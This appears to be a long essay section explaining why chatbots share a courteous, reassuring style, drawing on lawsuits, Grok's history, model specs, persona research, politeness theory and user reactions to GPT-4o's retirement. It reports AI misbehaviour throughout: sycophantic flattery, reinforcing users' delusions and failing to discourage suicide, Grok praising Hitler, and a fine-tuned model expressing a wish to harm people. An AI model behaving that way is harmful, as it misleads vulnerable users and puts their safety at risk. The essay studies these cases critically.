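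Legal pressure has since grown across the industry. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and others about sycophantic and delusional replies from their chatbots. On 14 October 2026, eight of these attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry.

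These suits came far too late to have created the style, and they challenge one of its main features, reassurance. A reassuring manner was once the cautious choice, but a chatbot that reassures a delusional user is now a legal risk. OpenAI's revisions to its Model Spec in October 2025 reflect this. They added a root-level section against language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant, and extended the advice on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. Under that guidance, the model should acknowledge the person's feelings without endorsing the belief. If the policy view is right, the shared voice should become somewhat less soothing over the next few years, at several companies at once.

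However, companies also have a commercial motive for less restraint, because they gain when people enjoy the assistant and come back, and flattery can help with that. OpenAI has promised to train its models to benefit users, not to raise revenue or keep people using the product when it does them no good. It probably made that promise because there is a temptation to do otherwise.

### Grok

Grok is the best test of this view among the large assistants because its maker, Elon Musk's company xAI, set out to give it a different voice. When xAI launched Grok in November 2023, it said that Grok had "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", and told people who hated humour not to use it. xAI modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and promised that it would answer "spicy" questions that other systems would refuse.

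Despite its rebellious persona, Grok behaved like its rivals in some ways. In December 2023 it refused a user's request, citing OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that Grok had picked some of it up in training.

In July 2025, an update to the version of xAI's Grok that replies to posts on X added instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, said the instructions had been live for 16 hours, and removed them. A Turkish court had meanwhile blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting the country's president.

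How much the episode hurt xAI is less clear. *Wired* reported that the US government's purchasing agency dropped a planned agreement with the company because of it. But within a week of the posts the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and the purchasing agency signed an agreement in September. A scandal over tone can hurt a company without ruining it, so xAI's rivals, too, are cautious by choice and not because the market forces them to be.

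Since then xAI has moved towards the common style in at least one respect. It promoted Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, partly for its emotional intelligence, and one of its examples was a consoling reply to someone who missed their cat. The technical report showed that Grok 4.1 was more sycophantic than Grok 4. Successive Grok models also became more conformist in Parikh's word census.

Grok partly supports the policy view. The company could make Grok ruder by changing its instructions, and politer again within a day. But Desai and colleagues found that much of Grok's writing still resembles that of a competitor whose manner it was supposed to reject, so the company's decision to be different did not produce a wholly different assistant. The distillation that Musk has acknowledged would explain some of this resemblance, because it can pass on the style of another company's model along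 with its abilities.

### The gap between the document and the model

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Some of the gap is intentional, since the company tries to write the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. It also describes causes that are harder to fix. Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

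*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI built to track the problem. The tests measure how well models follow the Spec, which covers personality and style as well as honesty and safety. OpenAI believes the results show broad improvement over time, and that a small part of the gain comes from judging old models by newer rules.

Its release notes for 2026 show what the gap looks like in practice:

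| Date | Model | Change to its manner |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and quicker to adapt its tone |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and less overly declarative phrasing |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overlong or bullet-heavy replies |
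| 29 October | GPT-6, for some users | More concise and less flattering |

OpenAI pays close attention to its assistant's voice, as the policy view predicts. In the note of 3 March, the company says that tone and conversational flow do not always show up in benchmarks but affect whether ChatGPT feels helpful or frustrating.

Yet several of these notes describe OpenAI removing habits it probably never asked for. I doubt that anyone there wrote an instruction to tease users with what they would never believe. The habit presumably came from training, and the company removed it after people noticed. The same note of 3 March attributes the changes directly to user feedback, so approval influences the style a second time, through complaints to the company. Anthropic's ban on "genuinely" and "honestly" in Claude's system prompt looks like a similar repair. In cases like these, companies use policy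 to filter habits that came from somewhere else.

Flattery is the hardest case for this view. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Eighteen months later, on the day it published the new Spec, it was still reducing "overly flattering language" in GPT-6, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The GPT-6 update went to signed-out users and those on the free and cheapest plans. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over once they reach their message limit.

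## The view that models learn a stock assistant character from text

The third explanation traces the assistant's character to the text a model learns from before it is trained to be an assistant. A base model can continue an angry letter, a sermon or a help-desk chat, and to do so it has to infer who is writing and how that person would go on. On this view, post-training selects one of these possible writers, "the assistant", and makes the model keep to that character. Where raters and company documents leave a trait open, the model relies on what it learned from text about helpful people and chatbots. Rival companies' models are trained on much the same text, so they fill these gaps in similar ways.

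Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* illustrates the difference between the model and the character it plays. When a user asks a chatbot whether it likes them, the model predicts how its character would answer. A model playing a friendly assistant says yes, but the same model playing Darth Vader would threaten to destroy the user.

### Fourteen invented conversations

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic wanted a general assistant to experiment on but had only base models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) describes how they made one by placing 4,600 words of invented dialogue before the user's request. The dialogue consisted of 14 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and the model continued in the same manner. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations ad hoc, before the team had any tests for them.

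jareddk, in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, published the text on GitHub. "HHH" stands for helpful, honest and harmless. The opening lines describe the assistant as "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable", and add that it doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful.

In the conversations, the assistant is friendly, tentative and rather chatty. When a user doubts that pasta water needs salt, it admits it isn't sure and suggests cooking two pots as "a fun experiment". It recommends Google or Wikipedia for a question about an election in Bangladesh, saying its memory is "a bit hazy", and responds to a medical problem with "Gosh!" When a user demands to know whether women should be housewives, it apologizes and gives the UN's position on women's rights, but offers no opinion. In a long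 conversation about a friend's unruly child, it mostly restates the user's feelings as questions, much as ELIZA did.

The replies have the courtesy, caveats and reluctance to take sides found in today's assistants, but not the orderly layout. Most are short, plain paragraphs without headings or bold type, so that part of the default style must have come from somewhere else.

None of the 14 conversations in the prompt shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. Askell and colleagues attributed this to the "personality" the models had picked up from the prompt. The models cannot have copied it from ChatGPT's replies, because ChatGPT came out a year later.

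A prompt takes up space in every conversation, so the researchers also trained its effect into the model, a method they called context distillation. They minimised this quantity:

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model being trained. KL measures how far apart two distributions are, as in preference training. When it is small, the new model predicts text without the prompt much as the original did with it. The new model did slightly worse than the prompted original, which contractors preferred about 53% of the time.

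Anthropic's prompt is a well-documented early version of the character, but the other versions did not necessarily come from it. According to one player, by 2020 people were already using AI Dungeon, a text game built on OpenAI's models, to set up chats with a friendly and very helpful AI. OpenAI also told its InstructGPT contractors to imagine a similar character, a customer assistant.

### A character with gaps

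In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues that researchers left this character almost undefined. Real people wrote most of the text that early base models were trained on, and predicting their next words well means inferring what they know and want. But no real assistant was behind the assistant's lines, which researchers wrote as a science-fiction author writes a robot's, imagining a kind of machine that did not yet exist. The description "helpful, honest and harmless" gives little indication of what the character enjoys or why it is so obliging, so the model has to guess. People then post its guesses online, later models train on them, and the character becomes more definite with each generation.

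In a comment under *the void*, nostalgebraist suggests that most of the assistants' noticeable traits, and perhaps all of them, are either choices someone made early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or details a model filled in because nobody had specified them. As a remedy, nostalgebraist proposes writing a complete character whose helpfulness would follow from the rest of its personality.

Some readers replied to nostalgebraist that companies have since filled much of the void. Chris Leong cited increasingly detailed model specs, and another commenter cited Anthropic's method of scoring replies against a single written character, which is more consistent than the tastes of many raters. Anthropic's 2026 constitution strengthens this reply, but OpenAI's cuts to its style rules in October 2026 may have reopened some of the gaps in ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's manner stays much the same without those rules,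 the model was probably already relying on a stock character.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, accepted most of the essay but doubted that online discussion of dangerous AI has much effect on the finished assistant. In his toy example of a model with one good persona and one bad one, more such discussion might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, while post-training shifts it vastly more. He was writing about safety, but the objection also applies to tone, because if post-training can overwhelm the effect of the text a model learned from, that text cannot explain much about the assistant's tone.

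Richard Ngo and Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, object that people are much the same. Ngo gives the example of a child who wants to be polite before knowing what politeness involves and works it out over time. This makes the void less strange, but it doesn't weaken the explanation of the shared style, since children who grow up around the same adults also learn similar manners.

### The persona selection model

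Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the idea a name and collect evidence for it, while claiming no originality. They hold that a base model learns to imitate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training refines one of them. Each training example then serves as a clue to what sort of character would reply in that way. In the strictest version of the theory, training works like Bayes' rule:

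P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) · P(character)

Suppose a model is equally likely to play a patient tutor or a brisk clerk, and the tutor is three times as likely to write a certain kind of encouraging reply. After one such example the odds favour the tutor by 3 to 1, and after five separate examples by 243 to 1. The model would also have the tutor's other habits, such as checking that the user has understood, even if no example showed them. Real training is messier, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of this view somewhat too strong.

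Several odd experimental results fit the theory. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, this did not happen, presumably because writing it on request does not imply a bad character. Other researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without including any German replies. The model answered in German when told to be Pangolin.

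An experiment by Tice and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite, bears on Hubinger's objection. Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to a model's early training text made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of malign AI made it behave worse. Post-training had therefore not removed the effect of that text on behavior, though nobody has yet shown the same for tone.

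Assistants also describe themselves as human in ways that no company is likely to have requested. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Raters' approval and company policy seem unlikely to explain that detail, but a model that borrows from human shopkeepers might well come up with it.

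None of this evidence is directly about courtesy or tidiness. The closest is Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training for warmth also increased factual errors. This may be because a character who talks like a close friend is also slower to correct people.

The theory is also hard to refute. Claude Haiku 4.5 once said in a single reply that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then that it was correct, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model was trying and failing to portray a consistent character. They may be right, but the theory needs sharper predictions if humanlike behaviour counts as evidence for it and any other behaviour counts as a failed portrayal.

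They leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message announcing a coin toss, in which heads meant a harmless task and tails a harmful one. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so post-training can change how a model writes the user's part as well as the assistant's.

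They also suggest that a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever persona best engages each user. Such an assistant could flatter one person and banter with another rather than play one stock character for everyone. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, adds that longer and more intensive post-training may make future models less like characters.

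### Directions inside the model

If the assistant is one character among many, researchers should be able to find it among a model's internal representations of characters. The model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and a trait can correspond to a direction in the space they form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a way to find such directions, called persona vectors, from nothing more than a description of the trait. Researchers collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't, then subtract one average from the other:

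v = mean(activity with the trait) − mean(activity without it)

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. They found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a multiple of a trait's vector to the activity while the model is writing strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. They then fine-tuned two small open models on various datasets. How far this training moved a model along a vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards. Marks and colleagues point out that prompts move models along the same vectors, which suggests that prompting and training both draw on traits the model already represents.

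*The Assistant Axis* extends the method to whole characters. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, collected 1,200 replies for each role, and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The main direction ran from roles such as bard and ghost to professional ones such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. It arranged the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was within 3% of the range from the professional end, but on the next nine directions it was at least 27% from either end.

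Google, Meta and Alibaba developed these models separately, but each company's assistant had about the same position relative to the other characters. The stock-character view predicts this kind of resemblance.

The direction also affects models that have had no post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and added it to base models from the same families as they completed sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The base models then more often described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and used words like "friendly" and "kind". They mentioned religious purposes less often. The speakers in Gemma's completions also became less outgoing and less anxious, and those in Llama's became less creative and curious. These changes roughly match the default style of chat assistants, including its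 blandness. But these base models date from 2024, when ChatGPT's replies had already spread across the web, so their descriptions of supportive professionals may partly reflect chatbot text.

Post-training ties the models to this character only loosely. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it when users asked for help with code or writing, and drifted away when users disclosed emotions or asked about the model's own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the character. The same kind of drift could explain why Bing Chat declared its love for Kevin Roose after he asked about its "shadow self", though nobody has published measurements of Bing Chat's internal activity.

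### Assistants that learn from other assistants

Newer base models are trained on a lot of chatbot-written text, and some developers also train on such text deliberately. In March 2023 a Stanford team made an assistant called Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Crowdworkers rated these models as competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that they had acquired its style and little of its factual accuracy. Style is evidently much easier to copy than ability, which could be why detectors mistake Kimi K3's writing for Claude's.

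Some models have copied the name as well. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, often identified itself as ChatGPT. A year earlier, Grok had cited OpenAI's policy. Such slips suggest that the model was trained on text from or about the other assistant, but they don't show how that text got into the training data. The developer may have deliberately trained on a rival's replies, or its web data may have contained many of them. By then, people were posting ChatGPT conversations on forums, and the phrase "as an AI language model" had appeared in product reviews and scientific papers.

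The influence can also be accidental. *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant* cites Anthropic's report on Claude 4, in which an early version of the model sometimes produced text resembling published transcripts of an experiment on an older Claude. Marks and colleagues report that internal features related to chatbots such as Alexa are commonly active when a model talks to a user. The writers who scripted Alexa's modest replies may therefore have slightly influenced how other companies' assistants talk.

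### How to test the view

Base models from before November 2022 could help to show whether the stock character comes mainly from human professionals or mainly from ChatGPT. Researchers would prompt them with only a label such as "AI assistant" and no description of its tone. If the models already wrote courteous, orderly and hedged replies, the manner could not depend on copying ChatGPT. If they wrote like cold science-fiction computers instead, human text alone would not be enough to produce it. Askell and colleagues used models old enough for this test, but their prompt asked for politeness.

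Either version of this view would be much weaker if post-training could produce any persona equally easily. Maiya and colleagues' character training gave small models sarcastic and malevolent personas with little loss of ability, so pretraining text doesn't force companies to make their assistants courteous. It may only make a courteous assistant the easiest to produce. To show this, researchers would have to compare how much training each persona needs.

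Some habits are also weaker in base models than the view suggests. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, base models gave in to unexplained objections less often than post-trained versions did. If giving in is part of the stock character, the models must have learned it during post-training, perhaps from example replies written by other assistants.

A more direct experiment would be to train two base models on the same text, with chatbots' replies removed for one of them, and then give both the same post-training. People would have to write the example replies for post-training, because chatbot-written ones would reintroduce the kind of text that had been removed. If both models turned out equally courteous and tidy, chatbot text on the web could not be an important cause of the style.

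## The view that users expect this tone, and how the expectation formed

Raters may approve of a courteous assistant, and companies may consider one safe, because people already expect courtesy from anyone who serves them. On this view, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sound alike for much the same reason that hotel receptionists do. Users apply the norms of service work to a machine that does similar work, and would find it faulty or rude if it broke them.

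Defenders of the mainstream style can point out that an assistant knows little about a new user. A lawyer in a hurry and someone whose father has just died can both tolerate plain courtesy, but banter suits neither. A predictable tone also saves users effort, since someone who asks an assistant twenty questions a day does not want to adjust to a new tone each time.

A well-known theory of politeness supports this argument. As *Should robots be polite?* explains, the theory treats politeness as a way of protecting "face", the public image that a person wants to keep. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who proposed it, add up three things to find how much politeness a remark needs:

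W = D + P + R

W is how much the remark threatens someone's face, D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how much the remark imposes on the listener. D is large for a new user, who is a stranger, and P is fairly large because the user can cancel a subscription. R is small when the assistant gives a recipe and larger when it says that a business plan won't work. Under this theory, an assistant should be polite by default and soften bad news the most. But the theory also implies that politeness should relax as two parties get to know each other, so it does little to justify an assistant that remembers a year of conversations and is still as formal as it would be with a stranger.

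Users are seldom polite to AI assistants. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorted 250,000 conversations by how the user addressed the AI. In 81.5% of them the user was blunt, giving commands without softening them or acknowledging the replies. Users were polite in 5.6% and rude in 0.9%. The assistant also makes most of the apologies, according to *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024). This imbalance fits the comparison with service work, where staff are expected to be polite even when customers are curt.

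It also fits a comparison with search engines, where people type bare commands without expecting courtesy in return. The 2024 study found signs of both attitudes. Users seldom said "please" in their first message, said it much more soon afterwards, and then said it less again. They tended to save their thanks for the last message. The researchers suggest that people start by treating the chatbot as a search box and then switch to something closer to human conversation.

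A bigger weakness in the argument is that different service jobs call for different manners. A waiter tries to please, but people pay an accountant to tell them what they can't deduct, and a writer who hires an editor expects criticism. Assistants do all these jobs. Service norms can therefore explain assistants' courtesy much better than the reassurance that Kumar and colleagues found in more than nine in ten replies in their tests.

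### Politeness towards computers

The best-known research on whether people apply social norms to machines is by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, whose findings Microsoft used in designing Bob. In *The Media Equation* (1996), they argue that people treat computers, television and new media like real people and places. Researchers call the part about computers the "computers are social actors" theory, or CASA. Its supporters typically took a known finding about how people treat each other and repeated the experiment with a computer in place of one of the people.

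Their most famous experiment, published in 1994, tested the rule that people are kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure:

1. A computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what the student already knew.
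2. It then gave a 12-question test, told every student that the same eight answers were correct, and praised its own teaching.
3. The students rated the computer's performance on 21 items, such as "helpful" and "friendly". Some did so on the same computer and others on an identical one in the next room.

Each group had ten students. Those who answered on the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, and those who used the other computer gave 4.5. The first group's ratings also varied less, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of white lies. The computer had never called itself "I" or mentioned feelings, and the students used computers every day. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that people in these experiments showed such effects even when they denied that computers deserved social treatment. Reeves and Nass therefore concluded that the response was automatic.

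Heyselaar repeated the experiment in the Netherlands in 2022 with 132 people and found no difference. Both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar attributes the earlier effect to novelty, since hardly anyone in the early 1990s had used a computer that behaved socially, whereas by 2022 a desktop that praised itself was old-fashioned. If that is right, people will eventually stop responding socially to chatbots as well. In one study that Heyselaar cites, people talked to a chatbot "friend" over three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable each time.

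Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants assumed the two computers were connected and were polite on both. The scores are consistent with this, since both groups in 2022 rated the computer about as highly as the politer group had in the original study. But scores from different countries and decades may not be comparable, and chance may have exaggerated the original effect in so small a sample.

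*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested the effects of flattery by having 41 people work with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattered participants knew that the praise had nothing to do with their work, but they still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than those who got neutral feedback. They responded much as people did to sincere praise. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) summarises a later study that found this response only in people with a lot of computer experience. That result doesn't fit the novelty explanation well, which suggests that newcomers should respond more strongly.

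Johnson and Gardner's experiment shows that the theory is hard to refute. They expected experienced users to be more open to advice from a computer on their own team, but these users were less open to it. The researchers then suggested a "black sheep" effect, in which groups turn against a member who reflects badly on them. On that reading, both accepting and rejecting the computer count as treating it like a person.

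The claim that any computer automatically brings out people's manners is therefore too strong. The narrower claim that a machine's wording affects how people judge it is better supported. In one experiment, people thought less of a telephone system that blamed them for failed speech recognition than of one that blamed noise on the line, and the system that blamed them also worked less well. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that people find polite systems more trustworthy. However, if the line was clear, blaming it was a white lie, which Anthropic's constitution would not allow Claude to tell.

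### The ELIZA effect

Reeves and Nass studied manners that people show to machines without believing that the machines have minds. The ELIZA effect, by contrast, is the tendency to believe that a simple program has understanding or feelings that it lacks. It is named after Weizenbaum's program, which turned users' own words back into questions that they found insightful. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, writing about the effect in the 1990s, gave the example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU". Someone might take this for gratitude, although the machine displays the same words after every transaction.

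The two responses can occur separately. A person may thank a voice assistant out of habit without thinking it cares, and another may believe a chatbot understands them and still order it around.

The effect could help explain the shared style because it makes a neutral tone hard to achieve. People don't expect a cash machine to ask how they are, but when a program answers a personal problem in fluent sentences, they may infer an attitude from what it leaves out. A reply without sympathy can then seem cold, so a company that wants to avoid complaints will add some.

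ELIZA had no information about boats when it asked about them, while a current assistant can plan a boat trip and spot a mistake in the tide times. People who credit today's assistants with competence are therefore often right. When people credit an assistant with too much, the mistake is now more likely to concern feelings. For example, someone may take "I'm so sorry you're going through this" as evidence of concern, although a company may have trained the model to write such sentences.

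### What people say they want

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. The answers came from PRISM, a survey from late 2023 that asked for two to five sentences in the respondent's own words. The researchers sorted the answers by the values they mentioned:

| What the AI should be or do | Share asking for it |
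|---|---|
| Truthful | 49% |
| Friendly, kind or supportive | 23% |
| Useful | 22% |
| Polite | 22% |
| Keep people safe | 21% |
| Easy to understand | 19% |
| Careful, and open about uncertainty | 18% |
| Adapt to the person or situation | 12% |
| Humanlike | 9% |

Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of respondents asked for, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, while others wanted unpopular views they thought polite society suppressed. Another 18% said the AI should not try to influence people or take sides, which resembles the companies' rules on politics.

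Far fewer people mentioned politeness than truthfulness, but 331 of the 339 who did were in favour of it. People disagreed much more about whether an AI should seem human. Among those who raised the subject, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. One respondent wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way", while others wanted the AI to keep its distance or found humanlike behaviour creepy. These answers support a courteous default more clearly than an affectionate one.

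However, the figures count only what respondents thought to mention in answers that averaged about 40 words, so someone who did not mention politeness may have taken it for granted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale were surprised that so many asked for it when most assistants were already polite. Two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately, so small differences between the percentages mean little. What people ask for may also differ from what they choose. In a sample of 50 conversations from the same project, the researchers found two in which the user had picked the reply with the most factual mistakes.

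Expectations varied with education and gender. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points less likely to ask for politeness. Men were about 6 points less likely to ask for politeness and 12 points less likely to ask for friendliness. The regional differences that the researchers highlight mostly concern other values. For example, respondents from Germanic Europe more often wanted caution, and those from Nordic countries more often wanted an AI that adapts to them. These comparisons were exploratory. The survey also probably understates how much countries differ, because everyone in the sample was an English-speaking crowdworker.

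Some work suggests that users' expectations differ between countries. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a study in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all wanted AI in education to be accessible. The Nigerians meant that its output should be good, while the Germans and Japanese meant that it should adapt to the student. In experiments on returning favours, Americans were more helpful to a computer that had helped them than to a different one. Japanese participants extended the favour to a second computer if it was the same brand. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that politeness depends on culture, but that models trained mainly on English text tend to follow the relatively direct norms of English speakers. An assistant's manner can therefore seem normal in one country and slightly off in another.

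### The replacement of GPT-4o

People also form their expectations by using the product. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online. GPT-5 was courteous by ordinary standards, but many of them found it cold and wanted back the manner they were used to.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another did not care whether GPT-5 was smarter, since "a lot of smart people are assholes". Others complained that GPT-5 deflected blame and ignored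 their emotions.

Some of the anger was about losing a choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Only 31 posts used these words, so the comparison is shaky. Still, OpenAI might have faced a smaller protest if it had introduced the same model as an option. GPT-5 also had a technical fault on its first day, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said made it seem much less capable.

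The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users. The posts show what the most upset users missed, but we can't use them to estimate how many people missed it.

OpenAI partly reversed its decision within days, bringing GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers. Fortune (2026) quotes Altman's message on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". The following week the company made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal, adding phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start". It said these were not flattery.

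GPT-4o remained available for another six months, and The Decoder gave its final date in ChatGPT as 13 February 2026. OpenAI said it was retiring the model partly because its potential harms were difficult to limit, according to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*. The company also said that it had built the warmth people liked into newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though people on the free plan could not choose it. Some users said the newer models did not talk the same way, and a few tried to train a copy on their own computers, using the original while developers still had access to it.

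GPT-4o had come out in May 2024, so its most devoted users had learned to expect its manner in 15 months at most. They can't have brought that expectation from dealing with staff in hotels and shops.

### Grief after updates, and companion apps

These learned expectations are strongest among users of companion apps. Customers of an app such as Replika pay for a relationship with one character, so an update that changes the character changes the product. People mostly use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to get something done, and the persona is part of how the assistant helps them. They can still get a spreadsheet fixed if an update makes the assistant slightly colder.

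Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared reactions to major updates of Replika and ChatGPT. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each update. Replika's update, in February 2023, abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. ChatGPT's update was the launch of GPT-5.

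| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products said the chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security and is not a problem in itself, but he sees a danger that a company's decisions can then hurt them. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a separate study of 30 disruptions to AI companions. Signs of grief, anxiety and suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts rose immediately after the disruptions.

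The larger rise on the Replika forum fits the difference between the two kinds of product, but the updates were not comparable, because Replika lost a whole function while ChatGPT lost a model. An unpopular update also attracts unhappy people to a forum, which would make the posts more negative even if no individual's mood changed. As De Freitas acknowledges, Reddit users are not typical, and words such as "depressed" in a post are not a diagnosis.

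People use the two kinds of product in overlapping ways. Boles cites a poll in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots, including ChatGPT, for personal matters such as relationship advice or social connection. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), based on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, studies people who use the general assistant as a companion. When an update disrupts the companion's behaviour, they write new instructions for it or try to move it to another company's AI. Some of OpenAI's customers therefore want a stable personality, though many more may hardly notice it.

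### Complaints of servility

Other users object to the manner that the #Keep4o campaigners missed. Eastwood (2026), in *I've told AI countless times to quit that servile tone*, a column in the *Irish Times*, complains that the assistant responds to this request by "snivelling", and compares the smoothness of the experience to Botox. In September 2026, TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* described Reddit users as divided over whether ChatGPT still flattered, or "glazed", people. Users generally found recent versions less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but the article raises the possibility that the flattery has only become harder to spot.

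One column and some forum threads weaken the idea that assistants sound as they do because users expect it, though they can't show how common the complaint is. A good receptionist is attentive without grovelling, and would stop apologising if a guest found it irritating. An assistant that answers a complaint about servility with more servility breaks the norms of service work. Training on approval explains this habit better than users' expectations do, since it can strengthen apology and agreement well beyond what anybody asked for.

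The complaints also make it hard for a company to know which expectation to meet. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025 and GPT-6 less flattering in October 2026. The complaints may come partly from two groups who want different assistants. But one person can also want both a friendly greeting and an honest verdict, and complain whenever either is missing.

### Which came first

Some of the expectation is older than ChatGPT. People were used to courteous service from humans, and Siri and its rivals had been answering politely since 2011. When OpenAI told the contractors who rated InstructGPT's replies to imagine a customer assistant, it relied on their existing idea of good service, so the expectation helped to cause the style.

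The surveys came too late to show how much chatbots shaped users' expectations. By the time PRISM asked people what they wanted, ChatGPT had been famous for a year. A respondent who asked for a polite, neutral AI that admits uncertainty may have been describing a lifelong preference or the chatbots they had used. The GPT-4o protest shows influence in both directions within a few weeks. Some users had come to expect a certain manner from using the product, and their complaints led the company to change its next one.

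A simple model shows why it is difficult to separate the two. Place styles on a scale from brisk to warm. Let E₀ be the style that users expected at the start and S₀ the style that companies first offered. In each period, users move a fraction *a* of the way towards the current style, and companies move a fraction *b* of the way towards what users currently expect. If neither side overshoots, they end up at the same point:

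final style = (b · E₀ + a · S₀) / (a + b)

If users adjust their expectations to close 60% of the gap between expectation and style in each period, and companies adjust the style to close 20%, the final style is three-quarters of the way from the users' original expectation to the companies' original choice. Users would then be right to say that the assistant sounds as they expect, even though the companies did most to determine how it sounds. The numbers are invented and real users do not all expect the same thing, but in general, a match between style and expectation today is no evidence of which had more influence on the other.

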